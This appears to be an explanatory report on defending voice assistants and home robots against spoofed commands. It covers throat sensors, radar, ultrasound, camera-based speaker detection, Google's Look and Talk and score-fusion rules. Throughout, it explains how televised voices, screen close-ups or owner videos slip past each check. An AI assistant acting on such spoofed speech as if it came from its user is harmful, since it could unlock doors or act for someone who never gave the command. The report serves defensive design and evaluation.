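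Feng and colleagues also argue mathematically that longer commands are safer. Suppose a command has *n* speech sounds, the sounds that don't match score *E* on average, and the threshold for a match is *t*. The chance of a false match is then at most exp(−2*n*(*t* − *E*)²), which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. The measured 0.09% is much better evidence than this formula, which gives a trend more than a guarantee. For "Unlock the front door", which has about 15 speech sounds, the limit is 30% with a threshold of 0.4 and an average score of 0.2. The formula also treats the scores of neighbouring sounds as independent, which they may not be.

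VAuth's main drawback is that somebody has to wear it. The sensor is less than 8 mm long, the comparison took about a third of a second, and the researchers estimated that a small battery would last around a week. In their survey of 952 Americans who had used voice assistants, 70% said they would wear at least one of the three versions. However, the respondents had just read about attacks on assistants, and no version appealed to more than 48%.

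### Why a second microphone proves less

A smartwatch is easier to wear every day than a sensor pressed to the neck, but it can't detect vibrations in the throat. However, it can record the command through its own microphone, giving the assistant two recordings of the same sound.

Shi, Zhao and colleagues, in *Defending against Thru-barrier Stealthy Voice Attacks via Cross-Domain Sensing on Phoneme Sounds* (2022), used a watch in this way to defend against voices from outside the room. They first showed that a loudspeaker playing at conversational volume behind a closed window or wooden door often woke smart speakers 2 metres inside.

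Glass and wood muffle a voice by absorbing most of the sound above 500 Hz. Some speech sounds have little energy at those frequencies anyway, so a simple test for muffling makes many mistakes. Shi's team found a clearer signal in the vibrations that recorded speech produces in a watch. After the wake word, the assistant and the watch both record the command. The software picks out the speech sounds that a barrier affects most, and the watch plays them from each recording in turn while its accelerometer measures how the case vibrates. Clear speech makes strong vibrations, and the patterns from the two recordings match. If the speech was muffled, the vibrations are too weak to stand out from the accelerometer's random noise, so the patterns differ and the system rejects the command.

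Twenty people gave 3,600 genuine commands in four rooms, a flat and three offices. The researchers also played spoofed commands through glass windows, glass walls and wooden doors. The equal error rate was 3.8% for other people's voices, 3.5% for recordings of the user and 3.9% for synthetic copies. For distorted commands that people can't understand, the paper gives 6% in one place and close to zero in another. The researchers left out brick walls, which block too much sound for such an attack to be likely.

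These are good results, but the method checks something different from VAuth. A match shows that the sound reached both the smart speaker and the owner's watch without passing through a barrier, which is also true of the character's voice. Shi and colleagues didn't test a television in the same room, but their method has no basis for rejecting one. It would be more useful against a neighbour's television or somebody shouting through the letterbox.

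A watch can do better if its accelerometer picks up the voice directly. Some of the same researchers had tried this in 2020 with a system called WearID, but the user had to speak within 30 cm of the watch. That means raising a wrist to the mouth, which is a small effort to unlock a front door.

### Sensing the throat by radar

Radar might provide the same kind of evidence as VAuth without a wearable. A millimetre-wave radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and measures the phase of the reflection, which is the point the returning wave has reached in its cycle. If a surface moves 10 micrometres towards the radar, the round trip shortens by 20 micrometres, which changes the phase of a 4 mm wave by 1.8 degrees. The radar can follow a vibrating throat or loudspeaker by measuring the phase thousands of times a second.

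The radar that Infineon proposed after the *South Park* episode would have checked for a person's presence by looking for a heartbeat. In *RADIOMIC*, Ozturk, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a commercial radar to measure the source of the sound itself. Their system separates vibration from other movement by its symmetry. A vibrating surface moves towards the radar as much as away from it, so it shifts the reflected frequency up and down equally, unlike someone walking past.

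RadioMic distinguishes a live speaker from a loudspeaker by measuring the share of reflected radio energy between 35 and 60 Hz. A person's body moves slightly during speech, which spreads some energy into that band, while a loudspeaker stays still. In a case study, one person spoke five sentences in two languages, and the researchers played recordings of them through loudspeakers at the same distance. RadioMic told the person from the loudspeakers with 95% accuracy from 40 milliseconds of data and 99.2% from 320 milliseconds.

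Such a short delay would suit a home assistant, but one person is far too few to show that the method works for a family. The range is also uncertain. RadioMic detected sound from loudspeakers up to 4 metres away with 91% accuracy, but that test measured only whether it could detect a sound source, not whether it could tell if the source was a live person.

RadioMic's liveness test judges what kind of object is vibrating. It doesn't compare the vibration with the words, so it also isn't a correspondence check. Ozturk and colleagues suggest combining radar with a microphone, and the pair would suit a comparison like VAuth's. The obstacle is signal quality, because speech that RadioMic recovered from a throat was hard to understand. However, matching two recordings may require less detail than understanding one.

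### Mouth movements and magnetic fields

Speaking also moves the lips and jaw, which disturbs radio waves and ultrasound near the face. *Anti-Spoofing Voice Commands* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes WISE, a system that compares this disturbance with the voice. WISE can use Wi-Fi or the radio tags found in access cards, but both need an extra radio module. It can also use sound near 20 kHz, which works with the device's existing loudspeaker and microphone.

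WISE also tries to establish who is speaking. Separate checks for a familiar voice and a moving mouth would both pass if an impostor played a recording of the owner while silently mouthing the words. Zhao and colleagues found that mouth movements differ between people but are fairly consistent for each person, so they had a neural network examine the voice and mouth signals together. WISE also adds random noise to its sensing signal and removes it on reception. The noise changes every time, so a recording of an earlier signal won't pass.

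Across six environments, WISE averaged more than 94% accuracy with a false acceptance rate below 4%. Its working distance was about 20 cm. That would suit a panel beside the front door, one of the uses its designers had in mind, but not a smart speaker across the room, because WISE would reject the owner speaking from the sofa as well as the character's line.

Magnetic sensing looks for a loudspeaker instead of a person. Most loudspeakers pass a changing current through a coil next to a magnet, so their magnetic field changes with the speech. A human throat has no such field. *MagLive* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures these changes with the magnetometer that smartphones already use as a compass.

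Twenty people supplied 1,000 genuine recordings, and the researchers replayed all of them through eight devices, including phones, a laptop and two smart speakers. They trained MagLive on five people at a time and tested it on the other fifteen, with an average equal error rate of 0.77%. When they left each playback device out of the classifier's training in turn, the rate stayed below 0.75% for all eight, so MagLive seems to handle unfamiliar loudspeakers much better than detectors that rely on sound. It also rejected all 200 compensated recordings, because adjusting the spectrum doesn't stop the loudspeaker's coil from moving.

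Sun and colleagues limited this method to 6 cm because its accuracy fell at greater distances. The field of a small magnet weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so at 3 metres it would be about 125,000 times weaker than at 6 cm. A phone can therefore check a voice that comes from right beside it, but a smart speaker can't use the method to recognise a television on the far wall.

### Missing wearables and crowded rooms

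People take off watches and necklaces to sleep, to shower or to charge them. Shi's system then rejects every command, and so does VAuth, because it has no vibration to match. An owner who had taken off the necklace to shower couldn't unlock the door for a visitor by voice. If the assistant skipped the check whenever the wearable was missing, it could obey commands from a television during those times.

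Feng and colleagues suggest varying the policy by command. A question about the weather could go through without a match, while a failed match on a sensitive command would produce a warning. Users could then still make harmless requests without the wearable.

A wearable also doesn't verify who is wearing it. VAuth accepts commands from whoever wears its necklace, so it relies on the owner never lending it. If a six-year-old puts it on, the vibrations from the child's throat will match the child's speech and the check will pass. Visitors can't pass at all, because they have no paired device.

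Having several people moving around affects each method differently. EchoSafe's design assumes a single user in view of the speaker. Speaker-Sonar accepts commands from any direction in which it has detected movement, so if children were playing in front of the television, it would also accept commands from the television. It ignores movement near the floor, which excludes most pets and robot vacuum cleaners, but not a dog on the sofa. It also can't tell family members apart and relies on voice recognition for that.

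Radar has an advantage here because it sorts reflections by distance. RadioMic separated two loudspeakers playing different speech at 0.75 and 1.25 metres, which a single microphone can't do. When the owner and television are aligned in the way that defeats Speaker-Sonar, RadioMic could in principle detect that the sound came from the television, 3 metres behind the owner. A child moving right beside the screen might still make the television pass as a live speaker, because the liveness test looks for small body movements and the child's would be at the same distance as the loudspeaker. Ozturk and colleagues didn't test that case.

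Crowds interfere least with VAuth, because other people's movements don't shake the wearer's skin. If three people are talking over the television, only the wearer's words should reach the assistant.

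## Matching a voice to a face and to someone addressing the device

A camera can tie a command to a person without asking anyone to wear a sensor. Speech moves the lips and jaw in time with the sound, so software can compare the video of each face with the microphone recording. This is a correspondence check, like VAuth's comparison of throat and voice, but it works from a distance and covers everyone in view. In the sofa example, the owner's lips are still while the character says to unlock the front door, so the owner can't have given the command. However, the camera may also see the television, where the character's lips move in time with the words.

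### How software finds the speaking face

Active speaker detection means deciding from sound and video which visible face is speaking. *Beyond Visible Speakers* (Wang and Van hamme, 2026) describes ROAM-ASD-C, a detector that set records on five standard tests. Tracking software first follows each face through the video. For each face, the detector then receives the sound, an image of the whole face and a close crop of the mouth. The mouth has its own input because many facial movements are unrelated to speech.

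Each input has its own neural network, which converts it into lists of numbers. The detector combines these lists through self-attention, a calculation that updates each piece of the input using a weighted mix of all the others. If a cup hides the mouth, the detector can give more weight to the sound and the rest of the face. Training it with some inputs missing prepares it for such gaps.

The result is a list of 256 numbers for each face in each video frame. The detector processes each face separately up to this point, and a further stage then compares up to six faces visible at the same moment. If one of three people has turned away and the other two are plainly silent, the voice more likely belongs to the person who has turned away.

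The detector then gives each face its own score in each frame rather than choosing a single speaker, so two people talking at once can both score highly, and everyone can score low. The second case is important in a home because when a narrator speaks from a television outside the camera's view, the detector should not attribute the speech to anyone in the picture.

Researchers grade these detectors by mean average precision. The detector scores each face in each frame, and the measure reaches 100% if all the speaking faces rank above all the silent ones. ROAM-ASD-C reached 96.8% on AVA, a set of film clips, and 88.8% on UniTalk, which has noisier and more crowded scenes. On AVA it scored 97.8% with one face in view and 91.4% with three. These figures measure how well the detector ranks faces, not how many spoofs a device would accept at a given threshold.

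Wang and Van hamme also built a version that can recognise household members by voice, using one to three recordings of each person, none longer than three seconds. It estimates whether a given member is speaking, even out of view, and which visible face the voice belongs to. They trained it with the voices of some people who weren't in the scene, so it learned to detect when a registered person was silent or absent. A home assistant could use this to check whether the owner is speaking, which is safer than checking whether any visible person is.

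### What the direction of the sound adds

A camera can't see people behind it, and lips are hard to read across a large room. *BEARING* (Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues, 2026) also uses the direction of the sound, measured with a ring of microphones beside the camera. The software learns which direction matches which part of the picture by noting where the sound comes from when each face appears to speak. It then marks the source of the voice in red, or draws an arrow at the edge of the picture if the source is out of view. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, uses the marked picture and the transcript to identify the speaker and the person addressed.

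The team tested BEARING on 9,498 utterances, most from recorded meetings and the rest from people wearing camera glasses in a noisy restaurant. Adding the red direction mark raised the share of correctly named speakers from 54% to 74%. When the researchers used the direction from a different utterance, accuracy in the meetings fell to about 35%, so the gain came from the direction and not from the presence of a mark. In the meetings, though, choosing the person seated nearest the measured direction was right 80% of the time, so the language model did not improve on geometry alone there.

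Direction helped far less in finding the addressee, raising accuracy by only about two points. Every method the team tried stayed near 50 to 60%, and the transcript alone did as well as the pictures. When a speaker was addressing one person, a simple rule based on turn-taking and attention picked the right person 79% of the time. It was harder to tell whether a remark was for one person or the whole group. Even with gaze labelled by hand, the methods got this right only 56 to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

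The glasses recordings are the closest to a household robot's situation, because the camera wearer takes the robot's place. The system recognised 47.1% of the remarks made to the wearer. When it was given a written summary of the speaker's gaze, the turn-taking and other measurements, it recognised 64.7%, though it still missed about one remark in three.

Vision is most useful when two voices come from the same direction. In recordings where two people less than 15 degrees apart spoke at once, matching by direction assigned 59% of speech segments to the correct face and matching by lip movements assigned 95%, though there were only 78 segments. Speaker-Sonar fails when the voices share a direction, as they do when the smart speaker is behind the sofa and the television is in line with the owner. A camera on the same shelf as the smart speaker would see the back of the owner's head and the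 face of the character on the screen. Active speaker detection would correctly attribute the command to the character, but a device that accepted commands from any speaking face would still open the door.

BEARING also needs time to learn a room. After one minute of a meeting, 78% of its matches between faces and directions were wrong, because only two or three people had spoken. It assigned 40% of speech to the right face, compared with 60% from video alone, but this rose to 72% after ten minutes. The system creates identities without enrolment, so it might link a face, a voice and a usual location for a newsreader who appears on television every evening, as it would for a family member.

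### Telling a person from a face on a screen

Developers largely train and test active speaker detectors on film and online video. *GateFusion* (2025) lists common test collections that include 38.5 hours of Hollywood film clips, about 30 hours of YouTube video in one set and more than 44.5 hours in another. In those clips, an actor delivering a line is correctly labeled "speaking". A high score for a television presenter is therefore also correct, because the detector's task doesn't include checking whether the person is in the room.

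The presenter may also pass a gaze check, because presenters look into the camera, and a picture of someone looking into the camera seems to look at the viewer from almost any angle. When the lips, voice and eyes are all consistent, the device has to rely on other cues.

The simplest check is to require both the face and the voice to match an enrolled user. This would stop nearly all broadcasts, because presenters aren't enrolled. It would also stop visitors from using the device, and it wouldn't stop a holiday video of the owner talking to the camera, in which the face, voice and lip movements all match.

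Distance is a less reliable cue if the device estimates it from the size of the face, because a television can show a face larger than life. A real head is about 23 cm high. A 55-inch television has a screen about 68 cm high, so a close-up can show a head 46 cm high. At 3 metres, that head takes up as much of the camera's view as a real one at 1.5 metres. A rule that accepts only nearby faces would reject most people in wide shots but could accept a presenter in close-up.

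Measuring depth directly would solve this problem. A depth camera can show that the face is really 3 metres away, and therefore twice life size. It can also show that the face is flat, whereas a real nose is several centimetres nearer the camera than the ears. A robot could detect this flatness with an ordinary camera by moving sideways, because a real person's nose would shift relative to their ears, while a face on a screen would only stretch or shrink as a whole. Checks for a solid shape fail against masks, but that doesn't matter when the face is on a television.

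The direction of the sound can't separate a television presenter's voice from the presenter's face, because the loudspeakers are beside the picture. But a camera can recognise the television and exclude any face inside the television's frame. This improves on Mark Lippett's idea of remembering the corner where the television stands, because the camera can find the television again after someone moves it. A depth measurement can also show when the owner is standing in front of the screen. Phones and tablets are harder to exclude because they are small and people carry them around.

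Reflected ultrasound can show whether the lips are physically moving. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Face Liveness Detection Using Unforgeable Lip Motion Patterns*, built a phone prototype called FaceLip that plays tones between 18 and 21 kHz and records their echoes. Moving lips change the length of the sound's path and so the phase of the echo, but lips in a video don't because the screen stays still. Like WISE, FaceLip randomizes its signal to defeat recordings, picking new frequencies for each check.

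In tests with 44 participants and a four-character spoken passcode, FaceLip wrongly accepted 3.6% of images and videos shown on screens. Sharper screens did not fool it more often, because this check does not use the picture. The researchers tested it at 18 to 26 cm, and accuracy in their laboratory peaked at 22 cm and declined beyond that. This short range limits FaceLip to the same uses as WISE, such as a panel beside the front door.

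### Recognising speech meant for the device

Even when the face and voice both match the owner's, the owner may be talking to someone else in the home. Detectors of device-directed speech are designed to distinguish a command to the device from a remark to another person.

People tend to speak to devices more loudly, slowly and deliberately than to each other, and at a higher pitch, according to Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026) in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*. Wording also helps show whether someone is addressing the device, since people rarely ask a friend to set a timer for eight minutes. Kim and colleagues cite an early system that combined the sound of an utterance with speech recognition output and reached an equal error rate of 5.2%.

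Better training has since improved small detectors that can run on the device. In *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) used a large speech recognition model to help train a small detector. This cut the equal error rate by 26% for commands with a wake word and by 19% for follow-up commands without one, compared with training the same small model alone. A 26% cut would turn a rate of 5% into 3.7%. Follow-ups are harder to detect because there is no wake word to indicate that the speaker is addressing the device.

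Microphones can also provide a rough substitute for gaze. Ahuja (2023), in *Practical and Rich User Digitization*, distinguishes the direction a voice comes from and the direction the person is speaking in. Software can estimate the second from the speech and its echoes, and so judge whether the person is facing the device. That would help when the owner turns towards the hall to call the daughter. It would be less useful against a television, because its loudspeakers usually face the room. A smart speaker on the shelf behind the sofa would pick up the character's line as if it came from someone facing the device.

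Some utterances are ambiguous whatever their tone. If the owner says "do it again", the words could be for the assistant or for a child who has just done a handstand. The Selective Attention System, built by the company Attention Labs, therefore gives much of the decision to what happened in the previous eight seconds:

1. Its microphones locate the main voice and suppress sound from other directions.
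2. A small neural network scores the utterance from 0 to 1 by its sound, without a transcript. If the device has a camera, the system adds the speaker's gaze and posture.
3. A second network looks at recent scores and pauses, and produces a multiplier between 0 and 1.
4. The system multiplies the two numbers and passes the audio on only if the result is at least 0.70.

If "do it again" scores 0.85 just after the owner has asked the assistant for something, the multiplier might be 0.95, which gives 0.81, and the device listens. In the middle of a family conversation, the multiplier might be 0.40, which gives 0.34, and the device ignores the same words. The multiplier can't raise a score, so history alone can't turn a remark into a command.

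Kim and colleagues tested the system on 60 hours of recordings from homes and offices, with one to four people present. Using sound alone, it recognised 83% of the utterances meant for the device, and 89% of the utterances it accepted were meant for the device. Adding a camera raised these figures to 93% and 97%. If a family gave 20 commands a day, the system would miss three or four without the camera and one or two with it. The camera helped most when four people were talking in a noisy room.

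How much conversation history helps depends on the test. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.95 to 0.57 when the researchers removed the history stage. But they had deliberately filled the recordings with ambiguous follow-ups and overlapping speech, so the drop could be smaller in a quieter household. Accuracy peaked with about eight seconds of history and declined beyond twelve, when older conversation became misleading.

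Television was the most common cause of false triggers. With a television on, the system accepted 7.8% of speech not meant for it, up from 2.1%. Kim and colleagues assume a home has about 100 stretches of speech an hour, 92 of them not meant for the device, so about seven of those would get through with the television on. Raising the threshold to 0.82 would cut this to about three, but the system would also refuse roughly one more of the family's commands each day. Most of what got through would be harmless dialogue, since the system doesn't check for a command, but a language model that treated it as the user's speech could still act on it.

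The first stage is meant to suppress the television, and removing that stage lowered F1 from 0.91 to 0.74 in sessions with a television on. When the owner is silent, however, the television may be the main voice in the room. Television characters who ask questions are especially likely to fool the system, because their tone resembles that of someone addressing a device. All these figures come from the company's own recordings, which it hasn't released in full, and Kim and colleagues call them indicative until others can confirm them.

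### Google's Look and Talk

One consumer product already combines most of these checks. Google announced Look and Talk in 2022 for the Nest Hub Max, a smart display with a camera. A user within 5 feet (1.5 metres) can look at the screen and speak without saying "Hey Google". Nguyen and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Look and Talk*, explain how eight machine learning models decide whether the user means to address the device:

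1. The display looks for a face in the camera's picture.
2. It estimates the distance from the size of the box around the face and ignores anyone who seems too far away.
3. Face Match, Google's face recognition system, checks whether the person has enrolled in Look and Talk.
4. A gaze model examines the whole face and the areas around the eyes. It estimates the angle of the gaze and whether the person is looking at the device, then smooths the results over several frames so that a blink doesn't interrupt them.
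5. An active speaker model compares five video frames of the face with half a second of sound and gives the probability that this person is speaking.
6. Voice Match checks that the voice belongs to an enrolled user and agrees with the face.
7. Speech recognition on the display produces a transcript.
8. One model judges from pitch, speed and hesitation whether the utterance sounds like a request, and another judges the transcript. The display also takes visual cues into account.

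The display contacts Google's servers to answer the request only after all these steps. The gaze requirement is strict at first, so that a passing glance doesn't activate the device, but it relaxes once the user starts speaking.

Look and Talk would handle the character in the drama well. Face Match should reject the actor's face, even if a close-up made the actor seem near enough. If the owner was standing at the display and looking at it when the character spoke, the owner's still lips and the character's unfamiliar voice should both stop the request. If the owner was chewing, the lip evidence would be less clear, but the voice would still not match.

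A close-up video of the owner speaking to the camera could pass the checks on face, apparent distance, gaze, lips and voice. If the owner was asking for something in the video, the transcript could pass too. None of the steps measures depth or tests for a living person. A photograph would pass fewer checks because its lips don't move.

Google built Look and Talk to make starting a conversation with the assistant more convenient and natural. Nguyen and Chaudhuri describe a video collection with more than 3,000 participants, which the company used to test how well the feature worked for different groups of people. They report no test with photographs, videos or recorded voices, and no false acceptance rate. The wake word also still works, so the wake word played on a television can activate the display without going through any of the eight steps.

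The feature was still available in March 2026, though only on the Nest Hub Max and only in English. A Google help page explained how to use it with both Google Assistant and its successor, Gemini for Home. In August 2026, Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* listed the Nest Hub Max among the devices that run the full new assistant.

According to the help page, the display may not be able to distinguish a user from a photograph or tell apart family members who look alike. Look and Talk switches off while the Nest Hub Max is playing music or video. That removes one source of confusing speech, but the display has no information about what a separate television is playing.

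### When gaze points to the wrong listener

Look and Talk can rely on gaze because its users know they have to look at the display. In ordinary conversation, people often look elsewhere. In the meetings that Lobandi and colleagues studied, speakers looked at the person they were addressing in only 45% of remarks to one individual. An owner who asks a robot to pick up a cup may well be looking at the cup rather than the robot.

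Le, Shimizu and colleagues (2018) encountered the same problem in an early attempt to combine gaze with wording, *Deep Learning Based Multi-modal Addressee Recognition in Visual Scenes with Utterances*. They paid online workers to imagine what people in photographs were saying and to whom. When the remark was for the photographer, who stood in for a robot, the speaker wasn't looking at the photographer in 89.6% of the cases the researchers checked. Invented remarks are weak evidence of how people behave, but the result explains why the researchers added the transcript to their model.

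Some agents now use language models to judge whether a person is addressing them. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) used LOOKAWAY, a set of 40 computer-generated conversations, to test how language models handle misleading gaze. Each conversation takes place in a virtual room with two people and an AI agent. The researchers decided in advance whom each remark was for, and the agent had to either answer or stay silent. In some conditions, the agent also received a line of text giving each person's distance and which way they were facing.

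Of the 1,200 remarks, 320 had wording that could suit either listener. The speaker faced the intended listener in 200 of these and the other one in 120. The table shows how often two models chose correctly on these remarks, first without and then with the line about where people were facing. A third model isn't included because it answered 61.9% of the remarks that were clearly meant for the other person.

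| Model | Facing the intended listener | Facing the other listener |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 56.0%, then 99.5% | 55.0%, then 9.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 70.0%, then 96.5% | 62.5%, then 11.7% |

Across the different versions of the test, the models followed the direction of the speaker's head in 85.0 to 94.2% of the misleading cases. Warning Qwen that this cue is sometimes wrong had little effect, reducing the share from 90.8% to 85.0%. A stronger warning, with an instruction to rely on the conversation when the cues conflicted, reduced the share to 81.7% but also lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 91.5% when the speaker was facing the right listener.

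These results are not as bad as the fall to 9.2% suggests. The wording was deliberately ambiguous, and four people who read such remarks without the line saying which way the speaker faced did no better than chance. Because the words favoured neither listener, it was reasonable for the models to rely on the direction of the speaker's head. LOOKAWAY doesn't test cases where the wording clearly indicates one listener but the speaker faces the other, as when an owner looks at a daughter but addresses the robot by name. The models were also small enough to run on a single graphics card, so stronger ones may do better.

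Gaze estimated from real camera footage also contains measurement errors. Al-Ratrout and colleagues cite a 2025 test on recorded three-person conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the addressee 80.9% of the time, compared with 80.6% for always giving the most common answer. Adding gaze estimated from video lowered the model's accuracy to 75.2%, either because the estimates were poor or because the model used them badly. LOOKAWAY avoids estimation errors by giving models the exact direction of every head, but the models still relied too heavily on head direction.

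The presenter on the television could mislead a household robot in the same way. The robot's vision software might report that a person 1.5 metres away is looking at the robot and speaking, without telling the language model that the face is on a screen. The models in LOOKAWAY usually answered when they received a report like this and the words left room for doubt.

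## Combining the signals and the risk of one being fooled

A household robot may use several of the checks described so far, and their results will sometimes conflict. When a television presenter looks into the camera and asks a question, the gaze and lip checks may both pass while a depth camera shows that the face is flat. The robot's rule for combining these results determines whether it answers.

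### Features, scores and decisions

Software can combine readings at three stages. Feature fusion joins the measurements from each sensor before any check evaluates them. ROAM-ASD-C, for example, merges its lists of numbers for the sound, the face and the mouth. In score fusion, each check scores how genuine the command seems, and a formula combines the scores. The Selective Attention System multiplies its score for an utterance by its score for the conversation so far. Decision fusion uses only the final result of each check, for example by requiring every check to pass. Google's Look and Talk comes close to this.

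Each stage discards information that the previous one had. If the owner is chatting while a television character gives an order, the microphone and the throat sensor both detect speech, and their separate verdicts don't reveal that the throat vibration doesn't match the order. A correspondence check therefore has to compare signals or features, though its result can be combined with the others as a score or a verdict.

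Combining verdicts lets an engineer see which check refused a command and lets a manufacturer add a sensor without retraining everything else. With feature fusion, a neural network usually learns how much weight to give each input, and it can get those weights wrong.

### Adding up the evidence

The standard formula for combining scores is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a lip-matching score of 80 occurs in 20% of genuine commands and 1% of spoofs. A score of 80 is then 20 times as likely from a genuine command as from a spoof, so its likelihood ratio is 20. For three scores, the ratio is

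*p*(*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ | genuine) / *p*(*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ | spoof)

and the agent accepts the command if the result exceeds a threshold. For any given false acceptance rate, this rule has the lowest possible false rejection rate, as Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues point out in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*. That holds only if the designer knows both probabilities exactly.

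Estimating them directly would take examples of every combination of scores. Designers usually avoid this by assuming that the scores are independent among genuine commands and also among spoofs. The probabilities then multiply, so the logarithms of the separate ratios add:

log ratio = log [*p*(*s*₁ | genuine) / *p*(*s*₁ | spoof)] + the same term for *s*₂ + the same term for *s*₃

A positive total means that the readings fit a genuine command better, and a negative total means that they fit a spoof better.

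The independence assumption allows voice and lip signals to be correlated overall, but it fails if a spoof that fools one check is also more likely to fool another. For example, a presenter shown in close-up can fool both the lip and gaze checks. Two checks that use the same microphone can also make the same mistakes. If one check always gives the same result as the other, adding its log ratio counts the same evidence twice. Language models can also make this error when they weigh related inputs.

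### Three checks and one television

Suppose a home agent has three independent checks, each of which accepts 10% of spoofs and refuses 3% of genuine commands. If a command must pass all three, the agent accepts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of spoofs. It also accepts 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 91.3%, of genuine commands and refuses the other 8.7%. The table compares this rule with two looser ones. Its last two columns give the share of spoofs accepted if one check always accepts spoofs, and if two do.

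| Rule | Genuine commands refused | Spoofs accepted | One check fooled | Two checks fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must pass | 8.7% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Two of three must pass | 0.26% | 2.8% | 19% | 100% |
| Any one must pass | 0.0027% | 27.1% | 100% | 100% |

In the household with 20 commands and two convincing spoofs a day, a system that requires all three checks refuses nearly two genuine commands a day and accepts a spoof about every 500 days. Requiring two of the three looks like a good compromise, because the system then refuses about one genuine command and accepts about one spoof every two and a half weeks.

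That compromise depends on the television fooling the checks only by chance. If it fools one check every time, the two-of-three rule accepts a spoof every two or three days, compared with every 50 days for the all-three rule. If it fools two checks, such as lips and gaze, the two-of-three rule accepts every spoof, because the fooled checks form a majority. The all-three rule then relies entirely on the remaining check and accepts a spoof every five days.

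Likelihood ratios show when each rule makes sense. A pass occurs in 97% of genuine commands and 10% of spoofs, so its ratio is 9.7. A refusal occurs in 3% of genuine commands and 90% of spoofs, so its ratio is 1/30. The family gives ten genuine commands for every spoof, so the odds are 10 to 1 before any check has run. After two passes and one refusal, the odds that the command is genuine are 10 × 9.7 × 9.7 / 30, or about 31 to 1. Those odds are more than good enough for a lamp, but if the family thinks that opening the door to a spoof is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a genuine request, the odds need to be better than 1,000 to 1. Only three passes achieve that, with odds of about 9,100 to 1.

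These odds also assume that the checks fail independently. If every spoof comes from a television that always fools the lip and gaze checks, a pass on either has a likelihood ratio of only 0.97. The same three verdicts, two passes and a refusal from the third check, then leave odds of about 3 to 1 that the command is a spoof.

### When one reading outweighs two

In score fusion, one sensor can outweigh the majority. Suppose the lip check gives a natural log ratio of +6, while the throat sensor and the direction check each give −2. The total is +2, so an agent with a threshold of zero accepts the command even though two of its three sensors indicate a spoof.

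The sum is correct if the ratios are. A log ratio of +6 means the reading is about 400 times as likely from a genuine command as from a spoof, and the two readings of −2 together favour a spoof by only about 55 to 1. The danger is that the designer calculated the +6 from test spoofs that didn't include faces on a screen. If the lips belong to a presenter shown in close-up on screen, the true ratio may be near 1 and its logarithm near zero, which would make the total about −4.

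*Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009) proposed a remedy for biometrics, the recognition of people by traits such as face and fingerprint. It extended the likelihood ratio to account for how secure each trait is. In a simplified version, if the designer assumes that 5% of spoofs will fool a given check completely, that check's ratio can never exceed 20, however convincing the reading. The +6 then shrinks to about +3, the readings of −2 hardly change, and the total is about −1, so the agent refuses.

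The weak point is the 5%, which data sheets don't list. Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledge in *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks* that assessments of robustness to spoofing had been subjective, with labels like "low", "medium" and "high".

### Evidence from faces and fingerprints

In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) tested a system that used face and fingerprint, and found that the false acceptance rate rose sharply when an impostor faked either one. They also argued that each added trait gives an intruder another point to attack. Many biometric designers had believed that an impostor would have to fake every trait to beat a combined system.

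Experiments of this period simulated perfect copies, in which the faked trait had the same range of scores as a genuine user's. Akhtar and colleagues simulated weaker fakes too. They took face and fingerprint scores from 517 people and set a likelihood-ratio rule to accept 1% of impostors who used their own face and finger. They then shifted the impostors' fingerprint scores towards those of genuine users. With one pairing of face and fingerprint software, shifting the scores just over 15% of the way was enough for the system to accept more than half of the impostors.

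Fake faces did less damage, though good enough ones still raised the rate above 10%. The fingerprint software was better at telling people apart, so it caught many impostors with fake faces, but the face software couldn't make up for a fake fingerprint. A home agent may have the same problem, since the failure of its normally most reliable sensor does the most damage.

In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) tested combined systems with actual fake traits. They confirmed that one fake trait could defeat a combined system, but also found that assuming the fake is a perfect copy of the real trait can be too pessimistic.

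The same group later measured how closely real fakes match genuine users, in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016). On a scale where 0 is an ordinary impostor's score and 1 is a genuine user's, the groups of fake fingerprints averaged between 0.08 and 0.40. Fake faces varied more. Masks and people's own personal photos averaged 0.38, but photos taken with the person's cooperation and shown on a laptop screen averaged 0.91. Some pictures on a screen are therefore very close to the worst case, at least for software that only compares faces.

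The 2016 study then compared ten rules for combining the scores, using fakes that had not been used to design the rules. The team randomly paired 500 fingers with faces from 50 people to create "virtual" users, and set every rule to refuse 2% of genuine users. The table shows average false acceptance rates over 25 runs for six of the rules.

| Rule | No fakes | Fake fingerprint | Fake face |
|---|---|---|---|
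| Add the scores | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Multiply the scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Use the lowest score | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Likelihood ratio, allowing for perfect fakes | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Likelihood ratio, allowing for strong but imperfect fakes | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% |

Preparing the likelihood ratio for perfect fakes raised its acceptance of actual fake fingerprints from 37.8% to 49.8%, while preparing it for imperfect fakes lowered acceptance to 31.9%. The results varied widely between runs, often by 15 percentage points or more for fake fingerprints, so small differences in the table mean little.

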